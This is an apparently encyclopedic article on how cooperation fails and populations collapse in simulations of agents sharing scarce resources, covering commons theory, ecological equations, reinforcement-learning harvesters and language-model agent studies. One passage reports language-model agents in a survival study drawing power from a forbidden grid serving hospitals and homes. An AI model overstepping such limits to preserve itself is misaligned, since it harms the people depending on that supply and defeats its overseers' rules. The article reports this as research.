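# Cooperation and population collapse in multi-agent simulations with scarce resources

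## What the simulations contain and what counts as collapse

A multi-agent simulation is a computer program in which many agents act in a shared world. Each agent is itself a program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action and observes the result. In many of these simulations, the agents live on a common-pool resource, a stock such as fish, grass or energy that any agent can draw on and that shrinks for all when one takes from it. An agent that runs short dies, meaning the program removes it from the world. Social scientists began building such simulations in the 1990s to study how societies form and fail. Artificial intelligence researchers now build them to see how AI agents treat one another when resources are scarce. Often the stock runs out, and a whole population (all the agents of one type) dies as a result.

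### The parts of a simulated world

The simulation in Masumori and Ikegami's *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) has nearly all the usual parts. Energy sources are scattered over a 30 by 30 grid and regrow after agents harvest them. Upkeep takes 2 units of energy per step from an agent that moves and 1 from an agent that stands still. An agent dies when its energy reaches zero. It can use 150 units to create an offspring. It can also give energy to a neighbor, or attack one, killing it and taking its energy.

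Other designs omit or change some of these parts. Many have no births, so the starting group can only shrink. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), agents lose energy for every token (a word or piece of a word) they generate, and those running larger models lose more per token. An agent with no energy left shuts down, but a donation from another agent can restart it.

The agents also differ. The simplest follow fixed rules, such as "move to the nearest cell with food". Others learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Such an agent begins by acting more or less at random and receives a numerical reward after each action, such as one point per fish. A learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to more reward over time more likely.

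In a language-model agent, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) reads a text description of the situation and replies with an action. The surrounding software carries out the action and writes the outcome into the next description. The agent's memory is also text. Masumori and Ikegami's agents kept notes that lasted three steps, while *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a log of events, a diary and a record of its relations with the others, along with a role and more than 120 tools. A reinforcement-learning agent has usually been through many collapses before evaluation, whereas a language-model agent typically starts with no experience of the simulated lake or pasture, only whatever its training text contained about fishing and sharing.

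### Where the design came from

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) described the problem before these simulations existed. In its example, a pasture is open to all, and each herdsman tries to keep as many cattle as possible. The owner of an extra animal keeps all the gain from it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman adds another. Hardin allowed that war, poaching and disease might keep the numbers low enough for centuries, but argued that ruin follows once life becomes stable. The pasture is an example of a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by taking more, but all are worse off if everyone does.

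The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career responding to Hardin's argument. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) compares Hardin's herdsmen to the suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whom the police keep apart, and objects that people who share a pasture can talk to each other and change their rules. Ostrom's team read more than 500 case studies and found 44 groups of coastal fishers and 47 irrigation systems described in enough detail to compare. Thirty-three of the fishing groups had their own informal rules about who could fish where and how. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. The cases were not a random sample of the world's commons, so they show that self-government is possible but not how often it happens.

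Ostrom thought Hardin's prediction of overuse largely held where people do not know one another and cannot communicate, and so cannot agree on rules. In laboratory experiments, players who could not talk overharvested even more than game theory predicted. Letting them talk reduced the overharvesting, even though nobody could enforce a promise. A simulation whose agents cannot talk, recognize one another or make rules therefore starts in conditions where Ostrom, too, expected overuse.

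Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell introduced the Sugarscape model in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*. Sugarscape is a grid on which sugar grows back at a set rate. Each agent has its own vision (how far it can see) and metabolism (how much sugar it burns per step), and it starves when its sugar runs out. The user can switch on births, trade, combat, pollution or disease. In *Replacing Sugarscape* (2023), Kremer-Herman and Gupta rebuilt the whole program and repeated its experiments. When they shortened the agents' fertile period by ten steps, the population boomed and slumped for several generations before it settled. In the disease experiment, the population fell to about 20 survivors and then recovered. They repeated that experiment 20 times with different random starting conditions, and disease killed every agent in two of the repeats, so a single run can be badly misleading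 about whether a population survives.

### A lake with five fishers

A lake that holds at most 100 fish can illustrate overuse. Each month the agents fish first, and then the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100. If five agents take 10 fish each from a full lake, the remaining 50 double to 100, so the agents can repeat this harvest indefinitely. Fifty fish a month is the sustainable yield of the full lake, the largest harvest that regrowth replaces before the next one.

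If each agent instead takes 12 fish a month, the first catch of 60 leaves 40, which double to 80. The second leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 fish but find only 40, and the lake is empty. The same happens if four agents keep to 10 and the fifth takes 20, because the total is again 60. The stock before each harvest is 100, 80 and 40 in both cases, so they can't be told apart from the stock record alone.

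When the group has already caught 50 fish, an agent is still tempted to catch one more, even though this would leave the group with two fewer fish next month. The agent gains one fish by catching it now, but only 0.4 of a fish by leaving it in the water if all five agents share next month's stock equally.

Over a longer period, an agent can catch more by taking 10 fish a month than by taking 20. If the agents divide the last 40 fish in proportion to what each wanted, the one that takes 20 a month ends up with a total of about 53. If it had taken 10 a month and the lake had lasted, it would have had 60 by the end of the sixth month. Taking 20 is better only for an agent that looks less than six months ahead or expects the others to empty the lake anyway.

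Recovery also depends on how soon the agents cut back. After one month at 12 each, the safe harvest, which is half the stock, has dropped from 50 to 40. If the agents then return to 10 each, the stock falls from 80 to 60, then to 20, then to nothing. If they instead catch 6 each for one month, the lake fills up again. After a second month at 12 each, only 40 fish are left, and the agents would have to stop fishing for a month and then fish lightly for another to refill the lake.

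### Three things that can collapse

This lake has undergone resource collapse, meaning that its stock has fallen to a level from which it no longer recovers, though no agent has died yet. Extinction is the death of every member of one population, and it is total if no agent of any type remains.

These outcomes need not occur together. A population can starve while the stock is healthy because it cannot reach the food or does not eat it. Agents with savings can outlive their resource for a while, and early deaths may reduce demand on the stock enough for the remaining agents to live on it. Studies often measure only one of the three outcomes. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a test in which language models fish under this same lake rule, and *Theory of Scene* (2026) still uses it. GovSim's "survival" score counts the months for which the stock stays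 above a threshold, not how many fishers survive.

Akkil and colleagues instead started five worlds with ten agents each and counted how many agents were alive after 15 days. An agent could die by running out of energy or by a vote of the others. Two worlds ended with no survivors. In one, the agents attacked each other and set fires, and all of them were dead within four days. The other had the same survivor count but hardly any violence.

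### Six causes of death and one test

Deaths alone are therefore not enough to establish that cooperation failed. An agent cooperates when it gives something up in a way that benefits the others, for example by harvesting less. Cooperation failed if the agents that died would have lived had the agents behaved differently towards one another, with regrowth, upkeep and the other rules of the world unchanged. The agents' motives do not matter, because five agents that misjudge how fast fish breed empty the lake just as five that do not care would.

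Whether deaths are avoidable depends on how the fishers' upkeep, the fish each needs per month to stay alive, compares with what the lake can supply. With an upkeep of 8, the five fishers need 40 fish a month, and the lake can supply 50. If they take 12 each, they catch 32 apiece before the fish run out, live through the fourth month on their savings, and starve in the fifth. All five deaths were avoidable. With an upkeep of 11, they need 55 fish a month, more than the lake can replace. Even if they take only what they need, the stock falls from 100 to 90, 70 and then 30, and runs out in the fourth month. No amount of restraint keeps all five alive, but four fishers would need only 44 fish a month, so only one of the five deaths was unavoidable.

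The table sets out six causes of death, each as it would appear at the lake, with the answer that the test gives.

| Cause of death | At the lake | Would different behavior towards one another have saved the dead? |
|---|---|---|
| Overharvesting | The agents take 60 fish a month and the stock runs out | Yes, if the lake can feed them all |
| Failure to supply a shared good | Fish breed only if someone clears the weeds, and each agent leaves the work to the rest | Yes, if the work would have kept the stock large enough |
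| Violence | One agent kills another for its store of fish | Yes, unless the victim was about to starve anyway |
| Competitive exclusion | A second population can live on a thinner stock, multiplies until the stock is that thin, and the first population starves | Only if the second population holds back for good |
| A supply too small for everyone | Five agents need 55 fish a month and the lake yields 50 | Not all of them |
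| Failure to take basic survival actions | The lake is full and an agent does not fish | No; the agent had only to fish |

This list leaves out disease and old age, which also kill agents in Sugarscape. Ostrom treats the first two causes as the two standard social dilemmas, in which people take too much from a common-pool resource or contribute too little to a public good. One person's use of a public good does not reduce the benefit to others. In both dilemmas, people are tempted to free-ride, which means benefiting from others' cooperation without bearing the cost.

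Competitive exclusion fits the test awkwardly. The losing population would have survived if the winners had limited their own numbers, but the winners would have gained nothing by doing so, so this is not a social dilemma. Counting it as a breakdown of cooperation would stretch the term to cover almost any contest with a loser.

In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), four copies of one language model have to last 13 turns, and each uses one unit of power per turn. Even in the scarcest setting, all four survive if each draws 2.5 units from a shared battery, so no agent had to die. The agents can also draw on a forbidden grid that supplies hospitals and homes. Only half of the agents that respected the ban survived, and agents almost never gave each other power. Because an agent can draw power only in the battery room, it could die either because others had emptied the battery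 or because it never went there.

*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports such inaction in an experiment with 540 language-model agents, 141 of which could stay solvent only by extracting heavily from a resource. Their extraction did not harm any other agent. None of them adopted the maximum extraction schedule, and between 22% and 32% of them went insolvent. The paper interprets this as the models following a cooperative script rather than the actual payoffs, but acknowledges that a pilot study cannot rule out other explanations. Whatever the explanation, the restraint was not cooperation, because no other agent benefited from it.

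Even real generosity can add to the deaths. When Hansen and colleagues told their agents to maximize the energy of the whole group, some gave away so much to restart others that they themselves shut down. Those donors would have survived if they had given less.

Scarcity is the hardest cause of collapse to separate from the others. In one of Masumori and Ikegami's trials, two agents start with 20 units of energy each and no food. If they stand still, both die within 20 steps. An attack or a gift changes who lasts longer but cannot keep either of them alive. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports games in which the upkeep rises from run to run. At 15 units a turn, the game lasted five turns. Two thirds of all actions were moves, as agents searched for food that was not there, and nobody traded. That outcome looks like the result of shortage alone. But in the runs with the lowest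 upkeep, 2 units a turn, only three or four of 16 agents were alive after 60 turns, and those runs contained 76 and 85 attacks. Shortage alone is a poor explanation for those deaths, and violence probably accounts for a good share of them.

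## Mathematical models of cooperation failure and extinction

In a mathematical model, unlike in most simulated worlds, researchers can start with a single cause of death and add the others one at a time. This helps explain when greed kills only the restrained agents and when it kills the greedy ones too.

### Two populations on one stock

Suppose N₁ restrained agents and N₂ greedy agents live on the grass of one pasture. R is the stock of grass, and time is measured in years.

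dR/dt = rR(1 − R/K) − (e₁N₁ + e₂N₂)R

dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ(c eᵢ R − m), for i = 1 and 2

The first equation is regrowth minus harvest. The regrowth is logistic, meaning that sparse grass grows at the rate r and growth slows to nothing as the stock nears K, the most the pasture can hold. Each agent of population i harvests a fraction eᵢ of the stock per year. In the second equation, c converts the harvest into births, and m is the death rate. A population grows if c eᵢ R is larger than m and shrinks if it is smaller, so its break-even stock is

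Rᵢ* = m/(c eᵢ).

Let K = 100, c = 0.1 and m = 0.14. Restrained agents harvest 2 percent of the stock a year (e₁ = 0.02) and greedy agents 7 percent (e₂ = 0.07). The restrained population then breaks even at a stock of 70, and the greedy one at 20. At any stock between 20 and 70, greedy agents multiply while restrained agents die out.

The restrained population dies out even if the grass recovers. Its yearly growth rate is 0.002R − 0.14, where R is the grass stock, and the greedy population's is 0.007R − 0.14. Two sevenths of the greedy rate is 0.002R − 0.04, so the restrained rate is always 10 percentage points below two sevenths of the greedy rate, however much grass there is. Since the greedy population cannot grow forever on a finite pasture, the restrained one must shrink to nothing.

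A numerical solution gives the same result. With r = 1, the restrained population on its own settles at 15 agents and a stock of 70. Ten years after one greedy agent is added, the stock has fallen to about 30, with 10 restrained agents and nearly 9 greedy ones. After 50 years, the stock is 20, and there are 11.4 greedy agents and 0.2 restrained ones. Less than one agent means the restrained population is extinct.

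The greedy agents end up no better fed than the restrained agents they replaced. Each eats 7 percent of a stock of 20, or 1.4 units of grass a year, which is what a restrained agent used to get from 2 percent of 70. The pasture now supports 11 agents instead of 15, but the greedy population survives. This replacement of one type by the other is competitive exclusion, and ecologists call the general result Tilman's R* rule, after the symbol for the break-even stock.

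### Adding a critical stock level

We now add a critical stock level of 30, below which the grass shrinks even if nobody harvests it. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect or critical depensation. It can arise, for example, in animals that have trouble finding mates when they are few. A common formula multiplies the regrowth term by (R/30 − 1), which is negative when R is below 30.

The restrained population can still survive on this pasture, at an equilibrium of 20 agents and a stock of 70. The greedy population has no such equilibrium, because it keeps growing until the stock falls to 20, by which point the grass is declining even without grazing.

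If one agent of each kind starts on a full pasture, the greedy population outgrows the restrained one at first. The grass stock falls below 30 shortly after year six, when there are about 13 greedy agents and one restrained agent. The grass then disappears, and by year 30 both populations are below one agent.

Extinction comes sooner when a greedy agent joins a settled population of 20 restrained ones. The stock drops below 30 in the fifth year, when 17 restrained and 3 greedy agents are alive. Greedy agents never become a majority. The stock collapses because the agents harvest more than it can regrow. Its maximum regrowth is 41 percent a year, at a stock of 65, but the 20 restrained agents already harvest 40 percent and the newcomer harvests another 7. If the newcomer had been restrained, the stock would have dipped to about 66 and then recovered. All of these deaths were avoidable in the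 sense that different behavior would have prevented them.

In these equations, greed alone can therefore explain exclusion, but not the extinction of the greedy population. Extinction requires a further condition, such as a critical stock level, a shared good that the population cannot live without, or a population so small that chance can end a lineage. The five-fisher lake had no critical level in its growth rule, but it ran dry because the fixed catch created one. The fishers took the same number of fish however few were left, and with a catch of 50 a month, any stock below 100 runs down to nothing. Agents on the pasture instead take a fraction of the grass, so they harvest less as it thins.

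### Evolutionary suicide

The greedy agents above arrived from outside, but they can also arise within a population by mutation and spread because they leave more offspring. Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when a population that could have persisted evolves so that it no longer can.

Earlier work had found that evolutionary suicide requires a discontinuous transition to extinction, in which the population falls to zero from a substantial size as the evolving trait crosses some threshold. In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001) worked out the full conditions at that threshold. If the population instead dwindled smoothly to zero as its agents became greedier, there would be hardly any agents left near the threshold, and the resource would be almost untouched. A mutant just beyond the threshold is by definition unable to live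 even on an untouched resource, so it could not spread. With a sudden drop, the resident agents keep the resource in a state where the mutant thrives, and the mutant ruins that state only after it has become common. Gyllenberg and Parvinen also proved that evolutionary suicide cannot happen in one family of age-structured models, because a mutant's success there does not depend explicitly on the residents' strategy.

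Evolutionary suicide requires both a jump and selection that pushes the population towards it. *Evolutionary suicide of prey* (Vitale and Kisdi, 2018) gives cases in which a threshold exists but the population evolves away from it. It also revisits the earliest example of evolutionary suicide, published by Matsuda and Abrams in 1994, in which prey die out by becoming more cautious. Prey that spend less time foraging are safer from predators but have fewer young. As the prey become more cautious, each predator takes longer to catch one, so more predators are hungry and searching at any moment. This increases the danger and favors still more caution, and the prey population shrinks until it crashes. The crash happens only if the predators have another source of food. If they depend on this prey alone, their numbers fall along with it, and the model has no such threshold.

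The harvesting model closest to the pasture is in Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*. Its resource has a full stock of 1 and a critical level of 0.125. Consumers differ in how intensively they harvest, and those that harvest more intensively always gain from it, so intensity rises each generation.

In one version, consumers also die from crowding. The system then has one stable and one unstable equilibrium, which move closer together as intensity rises and merge at an intensity of about 4.28. Above that, neither the resource nor the consumers can persist. The other version has no crowding, so how a consumer fares depends only on the stock, as on the pasture. Gyllenberg and Parvinen had proved that evolutionary suicide in such models cannot happen through the merging of two equilibria. Many biologists would have expected it to be impossible by any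 route, since selection here favors whichever consumer can live on the lowest stock.

Parvinen and Dieckmann found that the consumers still die out, because they overshoot. They multiply while the resource is plentiful and deplete much of it before hunger reduces their numbers. At moderate intensity, the resulting oscillations die away. At higher intensity they persist, and at about 0.224 one of them pushes the stock below the critical level. The consumers' break-even stock at that point is about 0.50, four times the critical level, so a population can destroy a resource even when the stock it needs is well within the safe range.

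The pasture has the same weakness. When the grass stock is above 65, thinner grass regrows proportionally faster, which dampens any disturbance. Below 65, thinner grass regrows proportionally more slowly, so disturbances grow. A population that breaks even at a stock of 50 could in principle live in balance with the grass, but the balance is unstable.

The warning signs also differ between the two routes. When balanced states merge, the consumer population declines gradually before the crash. When consumers overshoot, their population instead swings, sometimes reaching high peaks that an observer could easily mistake for good health.

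Since selection so readily favors greed, Parvinen and Dieckmann ask why life persists at all. They suggest that evolutionary suicide may be fairly common but go unrecognized, because the fossil record does not show why a species died out. They also point out that greed often has disadvantages. On the pasture it has none, but if greedy agents burned more energy and so died at a higher rate, their break-even stock would rise. At 3.5 times the restrained agents' death rate, it would reach 70 and the greedy agents would lose their advantage.

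### When agents produce what they live on

Greedy agents can do without restrained ones on the pasture, but not when the agents have to make the resource usable themselves. *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* (Schuster, Foxall and colleagues, 2017) models microbes in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow of fresh nutrient and an equal outflow that removes some of the contents, including cells. The microbes need an enzyme to digest the nutrient. Cooperators spend a share of their food on making the enzyme and grow at the rate qF(P) − D, where P is the amount of digested food, F(P) the growth it allows, q the fraction of food that cooperators keep for themselves, and D the outflow rate. Cheaters make no enzyme and grow at the rate F(P) − D.

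Schuster and colleagues proved that if any cheaters are present at the start, both types go extinct. The ratio of cooperators to cheaters falls at the rate (1 − q)F(P), the difference between their growth rates, so it falls whenever there is food to grow on. If there is too little food, the outflow washes both types away. If there is enough, cheaters replace cooperators, the enzyme runs out, and the cheaters starve because they cannot digest the nutrient themselves. The result does not depend on exact numbers and holds even if the inflow and outflow fluctuate. Without cheaters, cooperators can persist if they start with enough enzyme or digested food. A few experiments with microbes have produced such collapses, but cooperators often persist.

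Cheaters in this model can delay their deaths but not prevent them. They are free-riders in the strict sense and, unlike the greedy grazers, gain no lasting advantage from outcompeting others.

Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006), in *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, found that population decline can restore cooperation by making groups smaller. Their model uses the public goods game, in which each cooperator in a group contributes one unit, a multiplier increases the total, and all members share the result equally. With a multiplier of 3 and a group of eight, a cooperator gets back only 3/8 of each unit it contributes, so it would do better by defecting. In a group of two, it gets back 1.5 units, so it does better by cooperating. In general, cooperation gives an individual the higher payoff when the multiplier exceeds the size of the group.

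In most versions of the game the group size is fixed. Here it depends on how crowded the world is. Let x be the density of cooperators, y that of defectors and z the empty space, so that x + y + z = 1. Then

dx/dt = x[z(f_C + b) − d]

dy/dt = y[z(f_D + b) − d]

where f_C and f_D are the average payoffs from the game, b is a baseline birth rate and d the death rate. When defectors spread, payoffs drop, births drop with them and the population thins out. Many of the places in each group now stay empty, so the groups are smaller, and cooperation pays again.

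Whether this rescue comes in time depends first on whether defectors could survive without cooperators. Alone, they settle at a density of 1 − d/b if b is larger than d, and die out otherwise. Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008), in *Ecological public goods games*, calculated the outcomes for groups of up to eight with b = 1. With a death rate of 0.8, defectors can survive alone and the population never dies out. Defectors take over if the multiplier is below about 2.55, the two types coexist from there up to about 7.10, and only cooperators remain above that.

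With a death rate of 1.2, defectors need cooperators, and extinction becomes possible:

| Multiplier | Outcome with a death rate of 1.2 |
|---|---|
| Below 2.37 | Everyone dies out |
| 2.37 to 3.52 | Cooperators and defectors coexist, after swings that die away |
| 3.52 to 6.53 | They coexist without such swings |
| Above 6.53 | Only cooperators remain |

Even in the lower three rows, the population dies out if it starts at too low a density or with too many defectors. A population of only cooperators also dies out if it starts too sparse, because its members rarely find partners. Here the critical level applies to the agents themselves, and it limits the rescue because the drop in density that favors cooperation can also leave too few agents to recover.

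Cooperators and defectors can rise and fall indefinitely within a narrow range of multipliers between steady coexistence and extinction. The original analysis in *Evolutionary games and population dynamics* missed these cycles, but a published correction gives an example with groups of eight and a multiplier of 2.76. Steady coexistence returns at about 2.767. At multipliers slightly below 2.76, the swings quickly widen until the population dies out. Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli found no lasting cycles when the baseline birth rate was 1.

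### When a depleted environment changes the payoffs

Scarcity may also change behavior directly, by making restraint more or less worthwhile. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, let x be the fraction of cooperators and n the state of the environment, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). In a full environment the agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, so defecting always pays. In a depleted one the payoffs are reversed, and cooperating always pays. With the payoffs used in the paper's first example, the equations come to

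ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(3x − 1)

where a small ε means that behavior changes quickly compared with the environment. Cooperators gain ground while the environment is less than half full, and the environment improves while more than a third of the agents cooperate. The result is a loop. Cooperators restore the environment, the full environment favors defectors, defectors deplete it, and depletion brings the cooperators back. In this symmetric case the loop repeats unchanged forever.

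With less symmetric payoffs, the swings can either grow or die away. Let R, S, T and P be the payoffs for cooperating with a cooperator, cooperating with a defector, defecting against a cooperator and defecting against a defector. A subscript 1 marks the full environment and 0 the depleted one. The swings grow if

(P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) > (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀).

The left side is the gain from defecting in a full environment when the other agent defects, divided by the gain when the other cooperates. The right side is the corresponding ratio for cooperating in a depleted environment. In one of the paper's examples, the left side is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and the right side is 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, so the swings grow. The system alternates between near-complete depletion and near-full recovery, getting closer to each extreme and staying near it longer every time. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating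 tragedy of the commons.

If the inequality is reversed, the system settles at an intermediate state and the tragedy does not occur. In the same example, this would happen if a lone cooperator in the depleted environment earned more than 1.5 instead of 1. Avoiding the tragedy therefore depends on the reward for being among the first to hold back when others do not. In a depleted environment, extra rewards for cooperating with agents that already cooperate make the tragedy harder to avoid, because they reduce the right side of the inequality.

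This model tracks the fractions of cooperators and defectors, which add up to one whatever the population size, so it does not represent deaths. If agents had to consume resources to survive, the increasingly long periods near complete depletion would presumably starve them. The cycles are therefore better evidence about how behavior responds to scarcity than about survival.

Oscillations also depend on how the environment works. In the model of Weitz and colleagues, whether they occur does not depend on how fast behavior changes relative to the environment. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* attributes this to an environment that moves towards one extreme or the other in direct response to behavior. When the resource grows on its own, as fish and grass do, the relative speed determines whether oscillations occur. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource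 feedback* (2024) gives each place its own resource instead of one shared stock, and finds that the oscillations give way to a steady state if the resources update fast enough.

### Chance and sharing in small populations

The equations so far treat populations as smooth quantities and leave out chance. In a simulation, the single greedy agent that joined the restrained grazers could die before it had any offspring. At a stock of 70, it gives birth at a rate of 0.49 a year and dies at a rate of 0.14. If births and deaths occur at random at those rates, the probability that its line dies out early is 0.14/0.49, or about 29 percent. In those runs, the restrained agents would survive only because of luck.

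Chance can also wipe out a population that has no greedy members. Kochocki (2026), in *Threshold Resource Redistribution in Spatially-Structured Kinship Networks*, simulates agents that live for at most ten steps on a 16 by 16 grid, where they pair up and reproduce if there is space nearby. At each step, every agent receives a random number of resource units, which it cannot save for later, and dies unless it has at least one. The number follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, so an agent receives nothing with probability e^(−μ).

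Without sharing, the population needs an average of about 1.8 units per agent to survive. At that level, each agent has a 17 percent risk of receiving nothing at each step, and births barely keep up with deaths. Below it, extinction is the only stable outcome, though just below it a sparse population may last a long time before a run of bad luck ends it. The average agent at this threshold receives almost twice what it needs. The population dies out because the units are unevenly distributed and agents with a surplus don't share it with neighbors that have none.

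Sharing lowers the average resource level at which a population can persist. When Kochocki's agents passed part of their surplus to relatives, giving most to close kin nearby, populations persisted at averages as low as 1.24 units. Without sharing, an agent at that average would have a 29 percent risk of dying at each step. In a large population where anyone could give to anyone, passing on 55 percent of all surplus would cover every shortfall at the same average. Below an average of one unit, sharing cannot keep everyone alive.

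By contrast, at an average of 1.5, deaths among agents that do not share are largely avoidable. But sharing is unfair, because agents with many close relatives nearby live longer, while those at the edges of a family give more support than they get and die sooner.

Kochocki imposes the sharing rule, and the agents cannot refuse it. The model therefore measures how much sharing would help, but it does not show whether agents would continue to share their surplus if they could keep it.

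### Assumptions about mixing and learning

Most of these results assume that the population is well mixed, so any agent is equally likely to meet any other and all draw on the same stock. Schuster and colleagues state this assumption and name spatial structure as a major factor that favors cooperation. If agents and resources stay where they are, a greedy group depletes its own surroundings first, while cooperators elsewhere mostly benefit each other. Parvinen and Dieckmann add that neighbors in small local groups are often related, which can favor restraint. A proof that cheaters drive a well-mixed population to extinction is therefore weak evidence about a large grid where agents move slowly.

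The assumption about learning matters at least as much for artificial agents. In the harvesting and chemostat models, no agent changes its behavior. A greedy agent harvests 7 percent of the stock whether grass is plentiful or nearly gone, and the population changes only because some types leave more offspring. Models of evolutionary suicide usually also assume that mutations are small and rare, so that the population settles before the next one arrives. The equations of Weitz and colleagues can also describe agents that imitate whoever is doing better, but these agents respond only to present payoffs.

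Suppose that greedy agents stop harvesting whenever the stock is below 60. They then hold it near 60, far above the critical level of 30, and about 17 of them can live there indefinitely, each harvesting roughly a third of the time. An agent would only need to observe the stock to follow this rule, and a learning algorithm might well find it. However, an agent that never stops could exploit the others. It would still have births well above deaths at a stock of 60, and its descendants would multiply while the others waited for the grass to recover. A population of learners would therefore also have to learn how to deal with agents that do not stop.

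## Reinforcement-learning agents harvesting a shared resource

Unlike the greedy grazers in the equations, reinforcement-learning agents can in principle learn to stop harvesting when the stock is low. In the studies below, the number of agents is fixed and none can starve. Most of the programs restart the world after each round, called an episode, but the agents keep what they have learned. The results therefore concern resource collapse and lost cooperation, and are only indirect evidence about extinction.

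### Learning the value of a fish left in the water

Many of these agents use Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it will eventually collect if it takes action a in situation s, and corrects the estimate after each action. Barfuss (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, gives the rule as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

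Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, and max_b Q(s′, b) is the estimate for the best action available there. The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward at the next step counts compared with the same reward now.

Suppose one agent learns at the five-fisher lake while the other four always take 10 fish a month. The learner can either take 10 as well or take all 60 that the others leave. Taking 60 ends the episode, and the next one begins with a full lake. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking 10 fish a month forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 fish, while taking 60 at once is worth 60, so the agent does better by taking 10, but it has to discover this.

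Suppose both estimates start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. After the agent has tried the big catch once and then restraint once, the estimates are 6 and 1.54. If it keeps alternating, the estimate for restraint becomes the higher one only on the 38th try, because the 60 fish arrive all at once while the value of restraint builds up through the estimate for the following month. If the agent mostly repeats whichever action looks better and tries restraint only one time in 20, the change takes more than 500 tries in all.

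Restraint is worth more if 10/(1 − γ) is larger than 60, so the discount factor γ must exceed 5/6. This threshold applies only while the other four agents also hold back. If they take 12 each, they leave 52 fish, and the fifth agent can keep the lake full only by taking no more than 2 a month. That beats taking all 52 at once only if γ exceeds 25/26, or about 0.96. If the fifth agent takes 10 a month instead, it gets at most 24 fish before the lake is empty.

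Occasional lapses by the others matter almost as much. A learning agent has to explore by sometimes trying actions other than the one that looks best. Suppose each of the other four usually takes 10 but occasionally grabs everything. The discount factor times the chance that the lake survives the month must now exceed 5/6. With γ = 0.9, that chance must be above about 93 percent, so each of the others can grab everything in only about 2 percent of months (ignoring the rare months in which two agents do so at once).

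Five agents that begin by acting at random are far from this condition. Each learns at a lake that another agent soon empties, so its best response is to harvest as much as it can right away. Researchers call this environment non-stationary because the value of an action changes as the other agents learn. Independent learners can therefore overharvest even if they are all patient enough for restraint to be worthwhile.

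### Apples that stop growing back

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in a small video game. Agents walk around a map and collect apples, seeing only the area near them. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. If the agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode, which lasts about 1,000 steps. Each agent trains its own neural network by Q-learning and receives rewards only for the apples it collects. Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Firing takes time and earns no reward.

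An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. The regrowth rule was therefore not too hard to learn, and something else must explain why agents overharvested in groups.

An individual agent's reward is a poor indicator of the state of the group, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures, some of which GovSim later adapted for language models.

| Measure | How it is calculated | Example with 12 agents and 1,000 steps |
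|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total reward of all agents, divided by the number of steps | 1.2 if each agent collects 100 apples worth 1 each |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality | 1 if all collect the same, 1/12 if one agent collects everything |
| Sustainability | Average step at which agents collect their rewards | About 500 for a steady harvest, about 250 if it stops halfway |
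| Peace | Average number of agents not in time-out | 12 if nobody uses the beam |

Training went through three phases. In the first, which lasted roughly 900 episodes, the agents wandered and gradually learned to head for dense patches of apples. They found no benefit in the beam and stopped using it. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its highest level in all of training.

The agents then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map in each episode between about episodes 900 and 1,500. At the worst point, no apples could grow after about step 500. The agents were now collecting less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

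In the third phase, the agents learned that when apples were very scarce, removing a rival with the beam left more for themselves. They gradually began using the beam when apples were less scarce too. Peace fell, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents ended up behaving much less sustainably.

It is doubtful that this solves the commons problem. Perolat and colleagues put the word "solved" in quotation marks because the beam worked by reducing the number of agents harvesting at once. The same thing would happen at the lake if five agents wanted 12 fish a month each but one was always in time-out. The other four would catch 48, the remaining 52 would grow back to 100, and the lake would last indefinitely without any agent having learned to take less. A time-out does no lasting harm in their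 game because the agents don't need food. If they had to eat to survive, some of the removed agents might starve, and the stock would recover through the deaths that cooperation is supposed to prevent.

Some agents did learn restraint, but only on land they controlled. In one experiment, just one of the 12 agents could use the beam. It drove the others out of part of the map and harvested there without exhausting the apples, while the other 11 stripped most of the rest. The agent with the beam moved less than the others and collected more. Its restraint was not cooperation, since it kept the benefit for itself.

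Perolat and colleagues also gave all the agents beams and placed them on maps with walled regions. The easier a region was to defend, the more unequal the harvest became. Whichever agent first learned to keep the others out could take most of the apples for a long time. On one map, where some regions were richer than others, the other agents never caught up.

Most of Ostrom's fishing groups also had rules about who could fish where. Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Matrix*, note that long-lasting fisheries rely mainly on such rules, not on catch limits. It is presumably easier to check where people fish than how much they catch in total. But a fishing community can agree on boundaries that leave something for everyone, while these agents could not negotiate and could only use force.

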